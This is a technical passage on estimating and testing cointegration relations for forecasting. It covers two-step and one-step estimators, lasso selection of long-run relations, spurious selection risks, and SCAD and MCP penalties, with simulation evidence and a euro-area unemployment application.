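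The bias can also fall more slowly than theory suggests. Banerjee, Dolado and colleagues (1986), in *Exploring Equilibrium Relationships in Econometrics through Static Models*, simulated a relation with a true slope of −2 in which a tenth of the gap closed each period. The average bias was 0.589 with 33 observations and 0.468 with 66, although doubling the sample should have halved it.

They suggest treating a low R² in the first step as a warning sign. In their two-variable design, the bias was roughly four times 1 − R², or about 0.04 when R² was 0.99 and 0.4 when it was 0.90. The multiplier depends on the design. With several explanatory series, a high R² does not guarantee that each coefficient is accurate. R² can also be high just because of how the equation is written. For example, a regression of money on prices, income and an interest rate may have a high R² when a regression of velocity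 on the interest rate does not.

### Which variable goes on the left

The forecaster can regress y on x, or regress x on y and take the reciprocal of the slope. The two estimates of a differ by a factor of R², because the product of the two slopes equals R². For consumption and income, both regressions gave an estimate of 0.23.

The direction of the regression mattered more for interest rates. Engle and Granger regressed the yield on 20-year Treasury bonds on the one-month bill rate and found a slope of 0.785, with an R² of 0.866. Regressing the bill rate on the bond yield would therefore imply a slope of 0.785/0.866, or 0.91, for the original relationship. Their version of the efficient market hypothesis implies a slope of one, so the direction of the regression affects how well the data seem to agree with the theory.

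The choice of left-hand variable also affects the residual test. Engle and Granger used a 5 per cent critical value of −3.17 for the augmented test. For M2 and nominal national product, the statistic was −3.23 with money on the left and −3.13 with national product on the left, so the test indicated cointegration only with money on the left. MacKinnon's critical value for a sample of that length is about −3.4, which neither statistic reaches. His simulations did not include past changes in the test regression, so the comparison is approximate. The evidence that M2 and national product are cointegrated is therefore weaker than Engle and Granger's summary implies.

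When a test result is close to the critical value, MacKinnon suggests repeating the test with each series in turn as the dependent variable. This is a useful robustness check, but reporting only the most favourable result would make false findings more common.

### Low power

The residual test often misses cointegration. Engle and Granger simulated 1,000 pairs of cointegrated series with 100 observations each. When a fifth of the gap closed every period, the augmented test at the 5 per cent level detected cointegration in 31 per cent of samples. When a tenth closed, the detection rate was 11 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent expected for unrelated series.

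Unnecessary past changes in the test regression caused some of this weakness. Without them, the detection rates rose to 59 and 15 per cent. Power also depends on the short-run dynamics. In another design, where each change was strongly related to the change four periods earlier, the augmented test's detection rates were 90 and 61 per cent. Engle and Granger still recommended the augmented test because its critical values barely changed between the two designs.

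An alternative is to test γ directly in the one-step equation. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' designs with 66 observations and a tenth of the gap closing each period, a t-test on γ detected cointegration in 82 per cent of samples, compared with 11 per cent for a Durbin–Watson test on the first-step residuals. Part of that advantage reflects false positives, because with the usual critical values the t-test also found cointegration in 14 to 22 per cent of samples of unrelated series. The t-test too needs its own critical values, which Ericsson and MacKinnon (2002) provide in *Distributions of error correction tests for cointegration*.

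### Constants and trends

The first step should normally include a constant. Without one, the regression forces the relation through zero, which rarely makes sense when the series have different units. Including the constant makes the residuals average zero, so the residual test doesn't need one. The second step still needs a constant, as in the worked forecast.

Whether to include a trend in the first step is harder to decide. MacKinnon notes that the critical values for a constant alone assume series without drift, and may be misleading when the series grow on average. Adding a linear trend to the first step solves this problem, but makes the critical value for two series stricter, moving it from −3.34 to −3.78. It also makes the slope estimate less precise, because in a short sample a trending x looks much like the linear trend.

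The trend also changes the forecast. With a coefficient of 0.002 per period, the value of y that the relation implies for a given x rises by 2 per cent every ten periods, indefinitely. A forecaster might accept this for wages and prices, since productivity growth is a reason for real wages to rise. Without such a reason, the trend adds another extrapolation to the forecast. A trend in the second step is riskier because it makes the growth rate itself rise or fall without limit.

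### One-step estimation, dynamic least squares and Johansen's method

One-step estimation regresses Δyₜ on the separate lagged levels and the changes:

Δyₜ = c + b₀Δxₜ + γyₜ₋₁ + πxₜ₋₁ + past changes + eₜ.

The long-run slope is a = −π/γ. Because the one-step equation includes the delayed response of y to x, it removes most of the bias in Inder's table. It also makes tests on the slope much more reliable. In Inder's tests of a long-run coefficient at the 5 per cent level, the true value was wrongly rejected in up to 66 per cent of samples with the static regression and in 2 to 7 per cent with the one-step equation.

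Dividing by γ makes the estimated slope sensitive to errors in γ. If π is 0.2 and γ is −0.2, the slope is 1, but an estimate of −0.15 for γ raises it to 1.33, and an estimate of −0.25 lowers it to 0.8. Reed and Zhu (2016) warn that least squares underestimates the coefficient on the lagged dependent variable in small samples, and that the division magnifies this bias in the long-run effect. A forecaster looking one period ahead can avoid the problem by using the estimates of π and γ without computing a. At longer horizons, the forecasts depend more and more on the ratio.

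One-step estimation works best when only y adjusts. In Stock's calculations for 200 observations, y closed a fifth of the gap each period and the true slope was one. When x did not respond to the gap, the average one-step estimate was 1.002, against 0.902 for the static regression. When x responded as strongly as y, the averages were 1.045 and 0.912, so the one-step estimate was still closer to the true slope but was biased upward.

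Dynamic least squares keeps the regression in levels and adds past, current and future changes in x. With one change on either side, the first step becomes

yₜ = c + a·xₜ + d₋₁Δxₜ₋₁ + d₀Δxₜ + d₁Δxₜ₊₁ + error.

The added terms absorb the part of the gap that is related to changes in x, which is the source of the bias. Future changes are included because x may respond to the gap. The forecaster then computes the gap as y − c − a·x, leaving out the added terms, and goes on to the second step. The drawbacks are that the forecaster must choose how many changes to include and loses observations at both ends of the sample.

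Stock and Watson (1993), in *A Simple Estimator of Cointegrating Vectors in Higher Order Integrated Systems*, found that this method did well against other efficient estimators in simulations that imitated American money, income and interest rates. They then used it to estimate demand for M1 in the United States from 1900 to 1989. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of income was 0.88 to 1.06, so money demand rose roughly in proportion to income. Estimates from postwar data alone were unstable because income and interest rates had risen together for most of that period, and a better estimator could not separate their effects.

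Søren Johansen's method estimates all the equations of a VECM together by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. It first removes the influence of past changes from both the current changes and the lagged levels. It then looks for the combinations of levels that are most strongly correlated with the current changes. A stationary gap predicts changes, because the series move to close it, while a combination that wanders does not. The squared correlations λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_N therefore show how many long-run relations exist. To test whether there are at most r, the trace test uses

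−T Σ ln(1 − λᵢ), summed from i = r + 1 to N.

The forecaster starts at r = 0 and raises r until the test no longer rejects. A variant, the maximum eigenvalue test, compares r relations with r + 1.

Johansen's method doesn't require choosing a left-hand variable, allows every series to adjust, and can find several relations where the two-step regression assumes one. In large samples with a single relation, dynamic least squares is equally efficient, as Stock and Watson show. But Johansen's method requires many coefficients. With five series and three lags in levels, past changes alone take 50 coefficients, ten in each equation, which is a lot to estimate from a 28-day window. The method is also sensitive to the treatment of constants and trends, for which Stata offers five specifications. For larger sets of candidate series, penalised regression is a more practical way to limit the number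 of coefficients.

With two or three series and a short sample, one-step estimation is a sensible default if x does not respond to the gap, and dynamic least squares if it does. The static first step is adequate when adjustment is fast or the sample is long. Johansen's method is most useful when the number of relations is in doubt and the sample is long enough to determine it.

### Imposing the relation without a significant test

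The residual test has low power, so a non-significant result is often weak evidence against cointegration. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that two series are cointegrated, and that if they are, a tenth of the gap closes each period. In Engle and Granger's first design, the test would give a non-significant result 89 per cent of the time if the series were cointegrated and 95 per cent of the time if they weren't. Such a result should therefore lower the forecaster's probability only to 48 per cent. If the test had 90 per cent power, the same result would lower it to about 10 per cent.

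The two possible mistakes also harm the forecast by similar amounts. With a gap of 0.05 and γ = −0.1, imposing a false relation shifts the forecast by 0.005 one period ahead and by 0.033 after ten periods. Leaving out a true relation causes an error of the same size. Ignoring estimation error, the forecaster should therefore include the gap when the relation is more likely than not, which is a much weaker requirement than significance at the 5 per cent level. Averaging the forecasts with and without the gap is a reasonable compromise when the odds are close to even.

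Banerjee and colleagues caution against discarding a proposed long-run relation on the residual test alone. Whether a relation is likely depends mostly on what the forecaster knows about the series. For example, arbitrage ties the prices of the same commodity in different markets, and Covid-19 patients in intensive care come mainly from those already in hospital with the disease. In *Real Time Forecasting of Covid-19 Intensive Care Units demand*, Berta, Lovaglio and colleagues (2020) assumed one relation between the two patient counts and skipped unit-root tests on each series, partly because the initial outbreak would probably have distorted the tests.

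If theory also supplies the slope, imposing it avoids the small-sample bias, but a wrong slope leaves a random walk in the gap.

Strong evidence against a relation can outweigh a plausible reason to expect one. In Engle and Granger's 30 years of monthly data on American wages and prices, which economists might well expect to move together, the first-step residual behaved almost exactly like a random walk. Its Durbin–Watson statistic was 0.0054, and the residual tests were far from significant. A forecaster should leave such a gap out of the model. In less clear cases, the best check is to compare out-of-sample errors with and without the gap at the horizon of interest.

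## Two-step estimation with a lasso first step

The methods described so far suit two or three series that the forecaster has picked in advance. Often the forecaster has many candidates and no strong reason to prefer any of them. To forecast Mexico's case count from 28 days of data, for example, Medeiros and colleagues had ten candidate countries that the virus had reached earlier, plus two trend terms. They replaced least squares in the first step with a lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and sets some coefficients to zero. The lasso selects the series and estimates their long-run coefficients at the same time.

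### Why least squares fails with many candidates

With n observations, a constant and n − 1 candidate series, least squares fits the data perfectly. The estimated equilibrium gap is then zero on every date, so the second step cannot estimate how the forecast series responds to it. With more candidates, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly.

The fit becomes misleading well before that point. If the forecaster regresses noise on k unrelated noise series using n observations, the expected R² is k/(n − 1), which is 0.44 for 12 series and 28 observations. The estimated coefficients then add error to the forecast.

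Smeekes and Wijler (2018), in *Macroeconomic forecasting using penalized regression methods*, measured the loss of forecast accuracy in simulations with 100 observations. A stationary series depended on five others, which they mixed with irrelevant candidates. The table compares least squares with the lasso, whose penalty is chosen by either the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) or cross-validation, both explained below. Each error ratio is a method's mean squared forecast error divided by that of least squares on the five relevant series alone.

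| Candidates | Error ratio, least squares | Error ratio, lasso (BIC) | Error ratio, lasso (cross-validation) | Series kept (BIC) | Series kept (cross-validation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 50 | 1.92 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 8.3 | 15.7 |
| 100 | no unique solution | 1.28 | 1.24 | 9.8 | 19.5 |

With ten candidates, least squares was slightly better than the lasso. With 50, the least squares error was nearly twice that of the ideal regression, while the lasso's was only a fifth higher than the ideal.

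### The objective and the second step

The lasso chooses the intercept c and the coefficients β₁ to βₚ to minimise

(1/n) Σ (yₜ − c − β₁x₁ₜ − … − βₚxₚₜ)² + λ(|β₁| + … + |βₚ|).

The first part is the mean squared residual, and λ controls how heavily larger coefficients are penalized. Setting λ = 0 gives least squares, and a large enough λ makes every β zero. The penalty excludes the intercept.

The full procedure is:

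1. Run the lasso on the levels for a range of values of λ, and choose one.
2. Compute the gap ẑₜ as yₜ minus the fitted value.
3. Regress Δyₜ by least squares on ẑₜ₋₁, a constant and the changes in the selected series.

If the lasso keeps three series, the second step has only five coefficients, which is manageable with 28 observations.

### How the penalty shrinks the slope

The case of one candidate shows what the penalty does. Measure x and y from their means, and let s² be the variance of x and â the least-squares slope. Apart from a constant, the objective for a trial slope b is

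s²(b − â)² + λ|b|.

Suppose â is positive. For positive b, the derivative is 2s²(b − â) + λ, which equals zero at

b = â − λ/(2s²).

If this value is negative, the minimum is at b = 0 and the lasso drops the series. A negative â works the same way with the signs reversed. The lasso thus moves the slope towards zero by λ/(2s²), even when the series belongs in the relation.

Now let x grow by 0.03 a day for 28 days, let the true and least-squares slopes both be 1, and set λ = 0.01. The variance of x is 0.03² × (28² − 1)/12 = 0.0587. The lasso slope is therefore

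1 − 0.01/(2 × 0.0587) = 0.915.

Even a shortfall of 0.085 gives the estimated gap a trend, because the estimate now contains the true gap plus 0.085 times x, and x is trending. The trend adds 0.0026 a day. Since the intercept makes the trend part average zero, it runs from −0.034 on the first day to 0.034 on the last.

The forecast starts on that last day. Suppose y is on its true relation, x keeps growing by 0.03 a day and γ is −0.2. The correct forecast is then for y to grow by 0.03 a day. But by the estimated relation, y is 0.034 too high, so the equation forecasts growth of only 0.03 − 0.2 × 0.034 = 0.023. Forecast growth later recovers to 0.915 × 0.03 = 0.0274 and stays there. The forecast of log y is too low by 0.007 after one day, 0.035 after seven and 0.057 after 14. By then the forecast level is about 5.5 per cent too low, although the relation between the two series has not changed.

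In practice the second step would estimate a γ closer to zero. If the true gap has a standard deviation of 0.02, the false trend accounts for about half the variance of the estimated gap, and the estimate of γ shrinks to roughly −0.1. This reduces the 14-day error to 0.043, but the equation then corrects true gaps at only half the proper speed.

A longer window helps if the relation is stable. With a 56-day window and the same growth and λ, the slope would be 0.979.

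### Scaling the candidates

The shortfall λ/(2s²) depends on the units of x. If the forecaster multiplied x by 100, the shortfall, converted back to the original units, would drop from 0.085 to 0.00085. Using logarithms for every series does not fully solve the problem. A candidate that grows by 0.01 a day needs a slope of 3 to match y, and with λ = 0.01 the lasso would cut that slope by 0.77, or 26 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent for the candidate that grows by 0.03. The penalty favours fast-growing candidates even when slow-growing ones fit equally well.

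The usual remedy is to standardise, which means multiplying each |βⱼ| in the penalty by the standard deviation of its series. Both slopes then shrink by the same proportion. The first series to enter the model is also the one most correlated with y, whatever its units.

Standardising matters most when some candidates are stationary and others have unit roots. Mei and Shi (2022), in *On LASSO for High Dimensional Predictive Regression*, show that no single penalty λ in the plain lasso suits both kinds. A penalty strong enough to control the unit-root series removes useful stationary ones, and a weaker penalty lets in irrelevant unit-root series. In one of their simulations, with 120 observations and 240 candidates of both kinds, the root mean squared forecast error was 1.70 for the plain lasso and 1.27 for the standardised one. With 360 observations and 720 candidates, the plain lasso's error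 rose to 2.40 and the standardised lasso's fell to 1.21. When every candidate had a unit root and the penalty followed the theoretical rate, the plain lasso was usually slightly better.

Masini and Medeiros (2021), in *Counterfactual Analysis With Artificial Controls*, estimate the effect of a policy by predicting, from unaffected regions or firms, what would have happened without it. Their regression has the same form as the first step here, and they use weights that depend on the type of trend. A stationary series gets a weight of 1, a random walk without drift gets √n, and a series with drift or a deterministic trend gets the absolute value of its last observation. If all the series have the same kind of trend, the weights can all be 1.

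Choosing these weights requires a unit-root test on each series. Smeekes and Wijler point out in their 2019 review that tests at the 5 per cent level will wrongly classify about five in every hundred unit-root series as stationary. Standardising doesn't require these tests, so it is the better default for a mixed set of candidates.

### Whether to penalise a trend

A forecaster may add a linear trend to the candidates in case y grows for reasons that none of the other series capture. Leaving the trend unpenalised has the same effect as removing a fitted trend from y and every candidate before running the lasso. In the example, x grows at a constant rate, so removing its trend would leave nothing. The lasso would drop x, and the forecast would be a trend extrapolation.

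Penalising an unscaled trend gives almost the same result. The time index t with a coefficient of 0.03 fits y as well as x does with a slope of 1, but its penalty is only 0.03λ, compared with λ for x, so the lasso would select the trend. With standardised candidates, the two penalties are equal and the selection depends on which fits better. The selection matters because only a forecast based on x slows when x does.

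Medeiros and colleagues penalised their trend terms, and the lasso kept the linear trend in 41 to 63 per cent of windows, depending on the country. So even with other countries' data available, many of their forecasts were partly trend extrapolations. The safest choice is to leave the trend out unless there is a reason for the relation to drift. If the trend stays in, it should be standardised and penalised like the other candidates.

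### Choosing the penalty

The BIC balances fit against the number of series. For each λ the forecaster computes

n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n,

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of non-zero coefficients, and then picks the λ with the lowest value. With 28 observations, an extra series has to reduce the residual variance by about 11 per cent to be worth including.

The BIC has two weaknesses in this setting. As k approaches n, RSS approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit, so the BIC can favour a model that fits perfectly. The forecaster should therefore cap k well below n. The BIC also assumes independent residuals, but an equilibrium gap is usually autocorrelated. The 28 observations then carry less information than 28 independent ones would, so the BIC probably keeps too many series.

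Cross-validation chooses the λ that best predicts data left out of the estimation. Smeekes and Wijler estimate on the first two-thirds of the sample and evaluate on the rest. Mei and Shi divide the sample into ten consecutive blocks and leave out each in turn, so most of their evaluations also use data from after the omitted block. Smeekes and Wijler's design is closer to real forecasting. In a trending sample, the last third lies beyond the range of the estimation data, so the forecast errors there reflect the bias from a shrunken slope. But with a 28-day window, their design leaves only 19 days for estimation and nine for comparing penalties.

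In the simulations tabulated above, the two methods forecast about equally well, but cross-validation kept about twice as many series when there were 50 or 100 candidates. A likely reason is that λ controls both selection and shrinkage. A high λ excludes irrelevant series but biases the slopes of the relevant ones. Cross-validation directly measures how much that bias worsens forecasts, so it tends to choose a lower λ and keep more irrelevant series.

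### Re-estimating the selected relation

The forecaster can use the lasso only to select series, then re-estimate the long-run relation by least squares on those series. In the example, this restores the slope to 1 and removes the trend from the gap. A strong penalty then does less harm, provided it doesn't remove a series that belongs in the relation.

Medeiros and colleagues estimate the second step by least squares, but their forecast formula still uses the lasso coefficients to compute the gap. The second step does not undo the lasso's shrinkage of those coefficients, because it takes the gap as given and estimates only how y responds to it.

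Re-estimation is less reliable when the lasso selects poorly, because it removes the shrinkage that limits the influence of series kept by mistake. If the lasso keeps ten of 12 series in a 28-day window, the re-estimated relation will be almost as noisy as the original least-squares one. Re-estimation is therefore most useful when the lasso keeps only a few series and those series trend strongly. The bias from slow adjustment also remains if the forecaster re-estimates with a static regression. Applying the one-step equation from the previous section to the selected series deals with both problems, if there are enough observations to estimate the extra coefficients.

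### What the theory supports

An estimator is consistent if its estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. Consistency proofs for the lasso usually assume that the penalty exceeds the largest chance covariance between a candidate variable and the error, and that the candidates are not too collinear. The collinearity condition is harder to meet with unit-root series, because two independent random walks can be highly correlated in a finite sample, and with many candidates some of them will be.

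Mei and Shi proved that this collinearity gets worse slowly enough for the lasso to remain consistent, even with more candidates than observations. Let p be the number of candidates and s the number with non-zero true coefficients. If the shocks are independent over time, the sum of the absolute coefficient errors in the plain lasso shrinks at the rate

s²(log p)²/n,

while for independent data it shrinks at the rate s√(log p / n). The faster 1/n is the superconsistency of the ordinary first step, and the price for it is a stronger dependence on s.

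The result offers little reassurance about short windows. With s = 2, p = 12 and n = 28, the rate is 0.88, which is not small, though the bound also includes an unknown constant, so 0.88 only gives a sense of scale. The proof also requires s to grow more slowly than the fourth root of n, which is 2.3 when n = 28.

In this theory, the unit-root candidates also have no drift and, in the main results, are not cointegrated with each other. Cointegrated candidates need separate treatment. Masini and Medeiros use assumptions closer to the trending series that forecasters often have. Their theorem allows deterministic trends, random walks with drift and more candidates than observations. It also allows many small non-zero coefficients, provided their combined size is limited. If several stationary combinations include y, the estimates converge to the one with the smallest variance. That combination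 gives the tightest fit, but another may predict changes in y better.

In one set of simulations with 200 series and 100 observations, Masini and Medeiros gave every series a weight of 1, even though some had trends and others did not. They tested whether the prediction errors in three later periods were unusually large compared with the residuals. A 5 per cent test rejected in 6.4 per cent of samples, and in 7.7 per cent when each sample had only 50 observations in total. The fitted relation therefore predicted nearly as well just outside the estimation period as it fit within it, despite the imperfect weights.

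Real series may have roots close to 1 but not exactly 1. For example, a series that keeps 95 per cent of its previous level each period is hard to distinguish from a random walk in 100 observations. Gao and co-authors extended the consistency result to such series in *LASSO Inference for High Dimensional Predictive Regressions* (2024, final version 2026). Chen, Liao and colleagues report in *Cointegrated Regressors* (2026) that this result, too, requires standardising when some of the candidates are stationary.

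Even when its coefficient estimates are consistent, the lasso can select the wrong series, because an irrelevant series can keep a small non-zero coefficient. *Model Selection for Unit-root Time Series with Many Predictors* (2025) gives an example in which y depends on its own previous value and on one stationary series. If the candidates also include the value of y from two periods back, the lasso does not reliably select the correct model in large samples, no matter how λ changes with the sample size.

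### Spurious selection

These consistency results assume that the error in the levels regression is stationary, which for a unit-root y means that y is cointegrated with at least some of the candidates. They do not show that the lasso can detect whether such a relation exists. *Counterfactual analysis and inference with nonstationary data* reports that when there is no such relation, the estimated effect of a policy diverges, whether or not the policy had any effect. That estimate is the difference between the outcome and its prediction, so the prediction error also grows without limit.

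Medeiros and colleagues argue that if countries shared no common dynamics, the lasso would select none of them or leave a non-stationary residual. With trending series, the lasso is unlikely to select none. Suppose two unrelated series both grow by 0.03 a day on average, with independent daily shocks of 0.01. Over 28 days the growth dominates the shocks, and a regression of one series on the other has an R² of about 0.99. Because the lasso selects series by how well they fit, it is likely to keep such a candidate.

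Smeekes and Wijler report that the selection mechanisms in penalised regressions "cannot properly distinguish between cointegrated and spurious regressors". They therefore advise against estimating high-dimensional models in levels, and note that spurious results become more likely as the number of candidate regressors grows. In a small model, adding lagged levels protects against spurious regression. With many series, the lagged levels would require too many coefficients, and the lasso might drop them anyway.

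Forecasts can be good even when the first step selects the wrong series. When the simulated data did contain cointegrated series, Smeekes and Wijler found that penalised regression forecast substantially better than least squares, even though it often failed to identify the exact relation. A wrong series can do little harm if it shares the right one's trend and keeps sharing it over the forecast horizon. But if the resemblance was accidental, the two series will drift apart, and the equation will pull the forecast towards a relation that doesn't exist.

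### Testing the residual after selection

The obvious safeguard is a unit-root test on the lasso residual. Medeiros and colleagues ran this test after every lasso and rejected a unit root in all but one case. These rejections are weaker evidence than they appear, because the lasso selects the series and fits their coefficients to make that residual small.

The ordinary two-step regression has a milder version of this problem, which is why MacKinnon's large-sample critical value is −2.86 for a single series but −4.10 for a relation among four. His values apply only if the forecaster chose the series in advance. If the lasso picks three candidates out of ten, it has effectively compared many possible relations, so the correct value should normally be stricter than −4.10. A forecaster who uses −2.86 will accept far too many spurious relations.

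Shrinkage can cause the opposite mistake, failing to detect a real relationship. In the earlier example, the series were related, but the lasso left a trend in the residual, which makes a unit root harder to reject. Testing the residual after re-estimation is therefore better. Repeating the test in many rolling windows adds less evidence than the same number of independent tests would, because successive 28-day windows share 27 days.

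A forecaster can obtain suitable critical values by simulation:

1. Generate unrelated random walks with the same number of series, average growth, volatility and window length as the real data.
2. Apply the whole first step to them, including the choice of λ and any re-estimation.
3. Compute the unit-root statistic for the residual.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and find the value below which 5 per cent of the statistics fall.

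This accounts for the search among candidates, but with only 28 observations, even a properly calibrated test will probably miss most real relations. Engle and Granger's test often missed cointegration even with 100 observations and only two series. A related check is to add simulated, unrelated series to the real candidates and count how often the lasso keeps them. If it keeps them about as often as the real ones, its selections are weak evidence of which series belong together.

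A residual test is therefore not enough by itself. A forecaster can reduce the risk beforehand by limiting the candidates to series with a plausible reason to move with y. Another option, proposed in *An Automated Approach Towards Sparse Single-Equation Cointegration Modelling* (2018), is to penalise the error correction equation directly, regressing Δyₜ on the lagged levels and changes of all the series in a single step. Because Δyₜ is stationary, an unrelated random walk cannot explain much of it, so this method is far less prone to spurious regression. It also needs no prior tests for unit roots or cointegration. However, it must estimate coefficients for both the levels and the changes of every candidate, which is hard in a 28-day window.

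## When the candidate series are themselves cointegrated

Regressing the change in y on the lagged levels of many series protects against spurious regression, but an ordinary lasso estimates this one-step equation badly. The useful information is in small stationary differences between the levels, while the lasso penalises each level in proportion to its large overall variation. In a long enough sample, it drops the levels and therefore the equilibrium gap. Chen and colleagues prove this and recommend other penalties. The two-step method partly avoids the problem because the dependent variable in its first step is a trending level rather than a stationary change.

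### How the lasso loses the gap

Chen and colleagues explain the problem with a two-series example that Mei and Shi introduced. A stationary outcome depends on last period's difference between two cointegrated series. An error correction equation has the same form:

Δyₜ = γ(yₜ₋₁ − xₜ₋₁) + eₜ.

A forecaster who does not know the long-run relation enters yₜ₋₁ and xₜ₋₁ as separate candidates. Their true coefficients are γ and −γ, and at those values the standardised lasso adds a penalty of

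λ(s_y|γ| + s_x|γ|),

where s_y and s_x are the sample standard deviations of the two levels. Both levels wander, so their standard deviations grow in proportion to √n. The gap is stationary, and its contribution to the fit stays the same however long the sample is. Setting both coefficients to zero therefore costs a fixed amount of fit and saves a penalty that keeps growing.

Lowering λ as the sample grows does not solve this, because λ has to shrink more slowly than 1/√n to handle the stationary and unit-root candidates together. The total penalty therefore still grows without limit, and both estimates go to zero. Omitting the standardisation doesn't help either, because the unit-root candidates then need a λ that increases with the sample size.

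Suppose γ is −0.2 and the shocks to y and x are independent with variance 1. The variance of the gap is 2/(1 − 0.8²) = 5.56, and the gap accounts for 0.2² × 5.56 = 0.22 of the variance of Δy, on top of the shock variance of 1. A random walk with unit shocks has a typical standard deviation of √(n/6) over n observations. If the lasso gives the two levels the coefficients b and −b, it minimises approximately

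5.56(b − γ)² + 2λ√(n/6)|b|,

which moves the estimate of γ towards zero by λ√(n/6)/5.56. The table shows the result for λ = 0.15, ignoring sampling error.

| Observations | Typical standard deviation of each level | Penalty at the true coefficients | Lasso estimate of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.9 | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| 200 | 5.8 | 0.35 | −0.04 |
| 400 | 8.2 | 0.49 | 0 |

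If the forecaster knew the relation and entered the gap as a single candidate, the same λ would give an estimate of −0.17 at every sample size. Least squares produces identical forecasts either way, but Mei and Shi point out that the lasso does not, and they know of no penalised method that does.

Omitting the gap raises the mean squared error of the one-period forecast by 22 per cent in this example, though other candidates may offset part of the increase. Mei and Shi show that when the lasso drops the cointegrated levels, the coefficients of the stationary candidates adjust to capture the part of the gap correlated with them. Recent changes in y and x are natural substitutes because the gap is the sum of past differences between those changes.

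### Penalties that level off

The lasso penalty keeps rising with the size of a coefficient. Two alternatives level off: the smoothly clipped absolute deviation (SCAD), which Fan and Li proposed in 2001, and the minimax concave penalty (MCP), which Zhang proposed in 2010. Let t be the absolute size of a coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of its series. The penalties differ in how much they add for a small increase in t:

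- The lasso adds at the rate λ for every t.
- SCAD adds at the rate λ up to t = λ, then at the falling rate (aλ − t)/(a − 1) until t = aλ, and nothing after that.
- MCP adds at the rate λ − t/a until t = aλ, and nothing after that.

The penalty on one coefficient therefore never exceeds (a + 1)λ²/2 under SCAD or aλ²/2 under MCP. Chen and colleagues use the conventional values of a, which are 3.7 for SCAD and 3 for MCP. In the example, the penalties on the two coefficients total at most 0.11 under SCAD and 0.07 under MCP. Both totals are below the 0.22 that the gap contributes, and neither grows with the sample. Both penalties are flat at the true coefficients, so the estimate of γ is −0.2 in every row of the table. Near zero, both penalties work like the lasso and still remove irrelevant series.

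The disadvantage is that the objective can have several local minima. With 400 observations, the SCAD objective in the example has its lowest point at the true coefficients, but it also has a local minimum at zero. An algorithm that starts from zero and only moves downhill will stay there. Chen and colleagues try five random starting points around the lasso estimate and keep the solution with the lowest objective. This makes a bad local minimum less likely but cannot rule it out.

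A capped penalty may also fail to prevent overfitting when there are very many candidates, so their strongest theoretical result is for a version that also limits the total penalty over all coefficients. With probability approaching one, the estimate that minimizes this version's objective matches the least-squares estimate that uses only the true predictors. The proof requires that few series matter, that each long-run relation involves few series, and that the true nonzero coefficients are not too close to zero.

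Selection is harder in short samples. In a strongly trending sample, both coefficients are on the flat part of the penalty, and SCAD keeps the pair only if 4.7λ² is less than 0.22, so λ must be below about 0.22. At that λ, with 28 observations, a stationary candidate unrelated to y would enter the model more than half the time. A higher λ would exclude more of these candidates, but it would also exclude the gap.

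In their main illustration, Chen and colleagues run 1,000 simulations, each with 300 observations and 300 candidate regressors. Only six regressors matter: two stationary series, one separate random walk, and three cointegrated series whose combination is stationary. The benchmark is least squares on those six. Even at the best value of λ, the lasso's mean squared forecast error is more than 1.7 times the benchmark's, while the ratios for SCAD and MCP are close to 1. The stationary combination and the error both have variance 1, so omitting the combination would give a ratio of about 2. The lasso therefore achieves less than a third of the reduction in forecast error that including the combination makes possible.

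The design makes the gap unusually important. An error correction equation with γ = −0.2 loses 22 per cent when the gap is missing, compared with 100 per cent in this simulation, so the advantage of SCAD and MCP should usually be smaller than it is here.

With few candidates, the adaptive lasso is another option. It divides the penalty on each coefficient by the size of a first-round estimate, so large coefficients are penalized less. Lee, Shi and Gao (2018) prove in *On LASSO for Predictive Regression* that if the first round uses least squares, the adaptive lasso keeps every relevant cointegrated series in large samples. It may also keep some irrelevant series, but never a whole cointegrated group of them. The remaining irrelevant series then behave like separate random walks, and a second round of the adaptive lasso removes them.

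Lee and colleagues also simulated a mixture of eight stationary, unit-root and cointegrated candidates. The table shows the mean squared forecast errors.

| Observations | Least squares | Standardised lasso | Adaptive lasso, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.074 | 1.066 | 1.051 |
| 200 | 1.082 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| 800 | 1.005 | 1.049 | 1.000 |

The standardised lasso is slightly better than least squares in the two smaller samples and 4 per cent worse with 800 observations, a change in the direction the theory predicts. The adaptive lasso, however, needs good initial estimates. Least squares cannot provide them when there are more candidates than observations, and Chen and colleagues note that an adaptive lasso started from an ordinary lasso inherits the ordinary lasso's inconsistency.

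### Forecasts of euro-area unemployment

Chen and colleagues tested the penalties on the euro area's monthly unemployment rate, forecasting one to three months ahead with data from January 2000 to September 2025. One set of predictors has 38 series for the euro area as a whole, including past unemployment. The other adds series for the ten largest member countries, for a total of 368. They re-estimated every model in rolling windows of 10, 15 or 20 years. In each comparison, the benchmark is the most accurate of three simple extrapolations: no change, a random walk with drift, and an autoregression.

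The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points for some of the comparisons.

| Test period and window | Months ahead | Best extrapolation | Lasso, 38 series | SCAD, 38 series | Lasso, 368 series | SCAD, 368 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2025, 10 years | 2 | 0.166 | 0.178 | 0.140 | 0.182 | 0.136 |
| 2010–2025, 10 years | 3 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.221 | 0.256 | 0.207 |
| 2020–2025, 10 years | 3 | 0.284 | 0.287 | 0.278 | 0.288 | 0.280 |
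| 2020–2025, 20 years | 2 | 0.209 | 0.197 | 0.162 | 0.205 | 0.131 |
| 2020–2025, 20 years | 3 | 0.287 | 0.265 | 0.241 | 0.280 | 0.192 |

SCAD and MCP beat both the lasso and the best extrapolation in all 18 combinations of test period, window and horizon, but the gain varies a lot. For three-month forecasts in 2020–2025 with all 368 series, SCAD's error ratio against the best extrapolation is 0.67 with a 20-year window and 0.98 with a 10-year window. The 18 results also overlap, because every test period includes 2020–2025.

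The lasso kept only 2.2 of the 37 outside predictors on average, nearly all of them confidence indicators. SCAD kept 7.9, spread across financial, industrial, price and confidence series. These selections are consistent with the lasso dropping cointegrated series, since tests found cointegration within the industrial, price and confidence groups.

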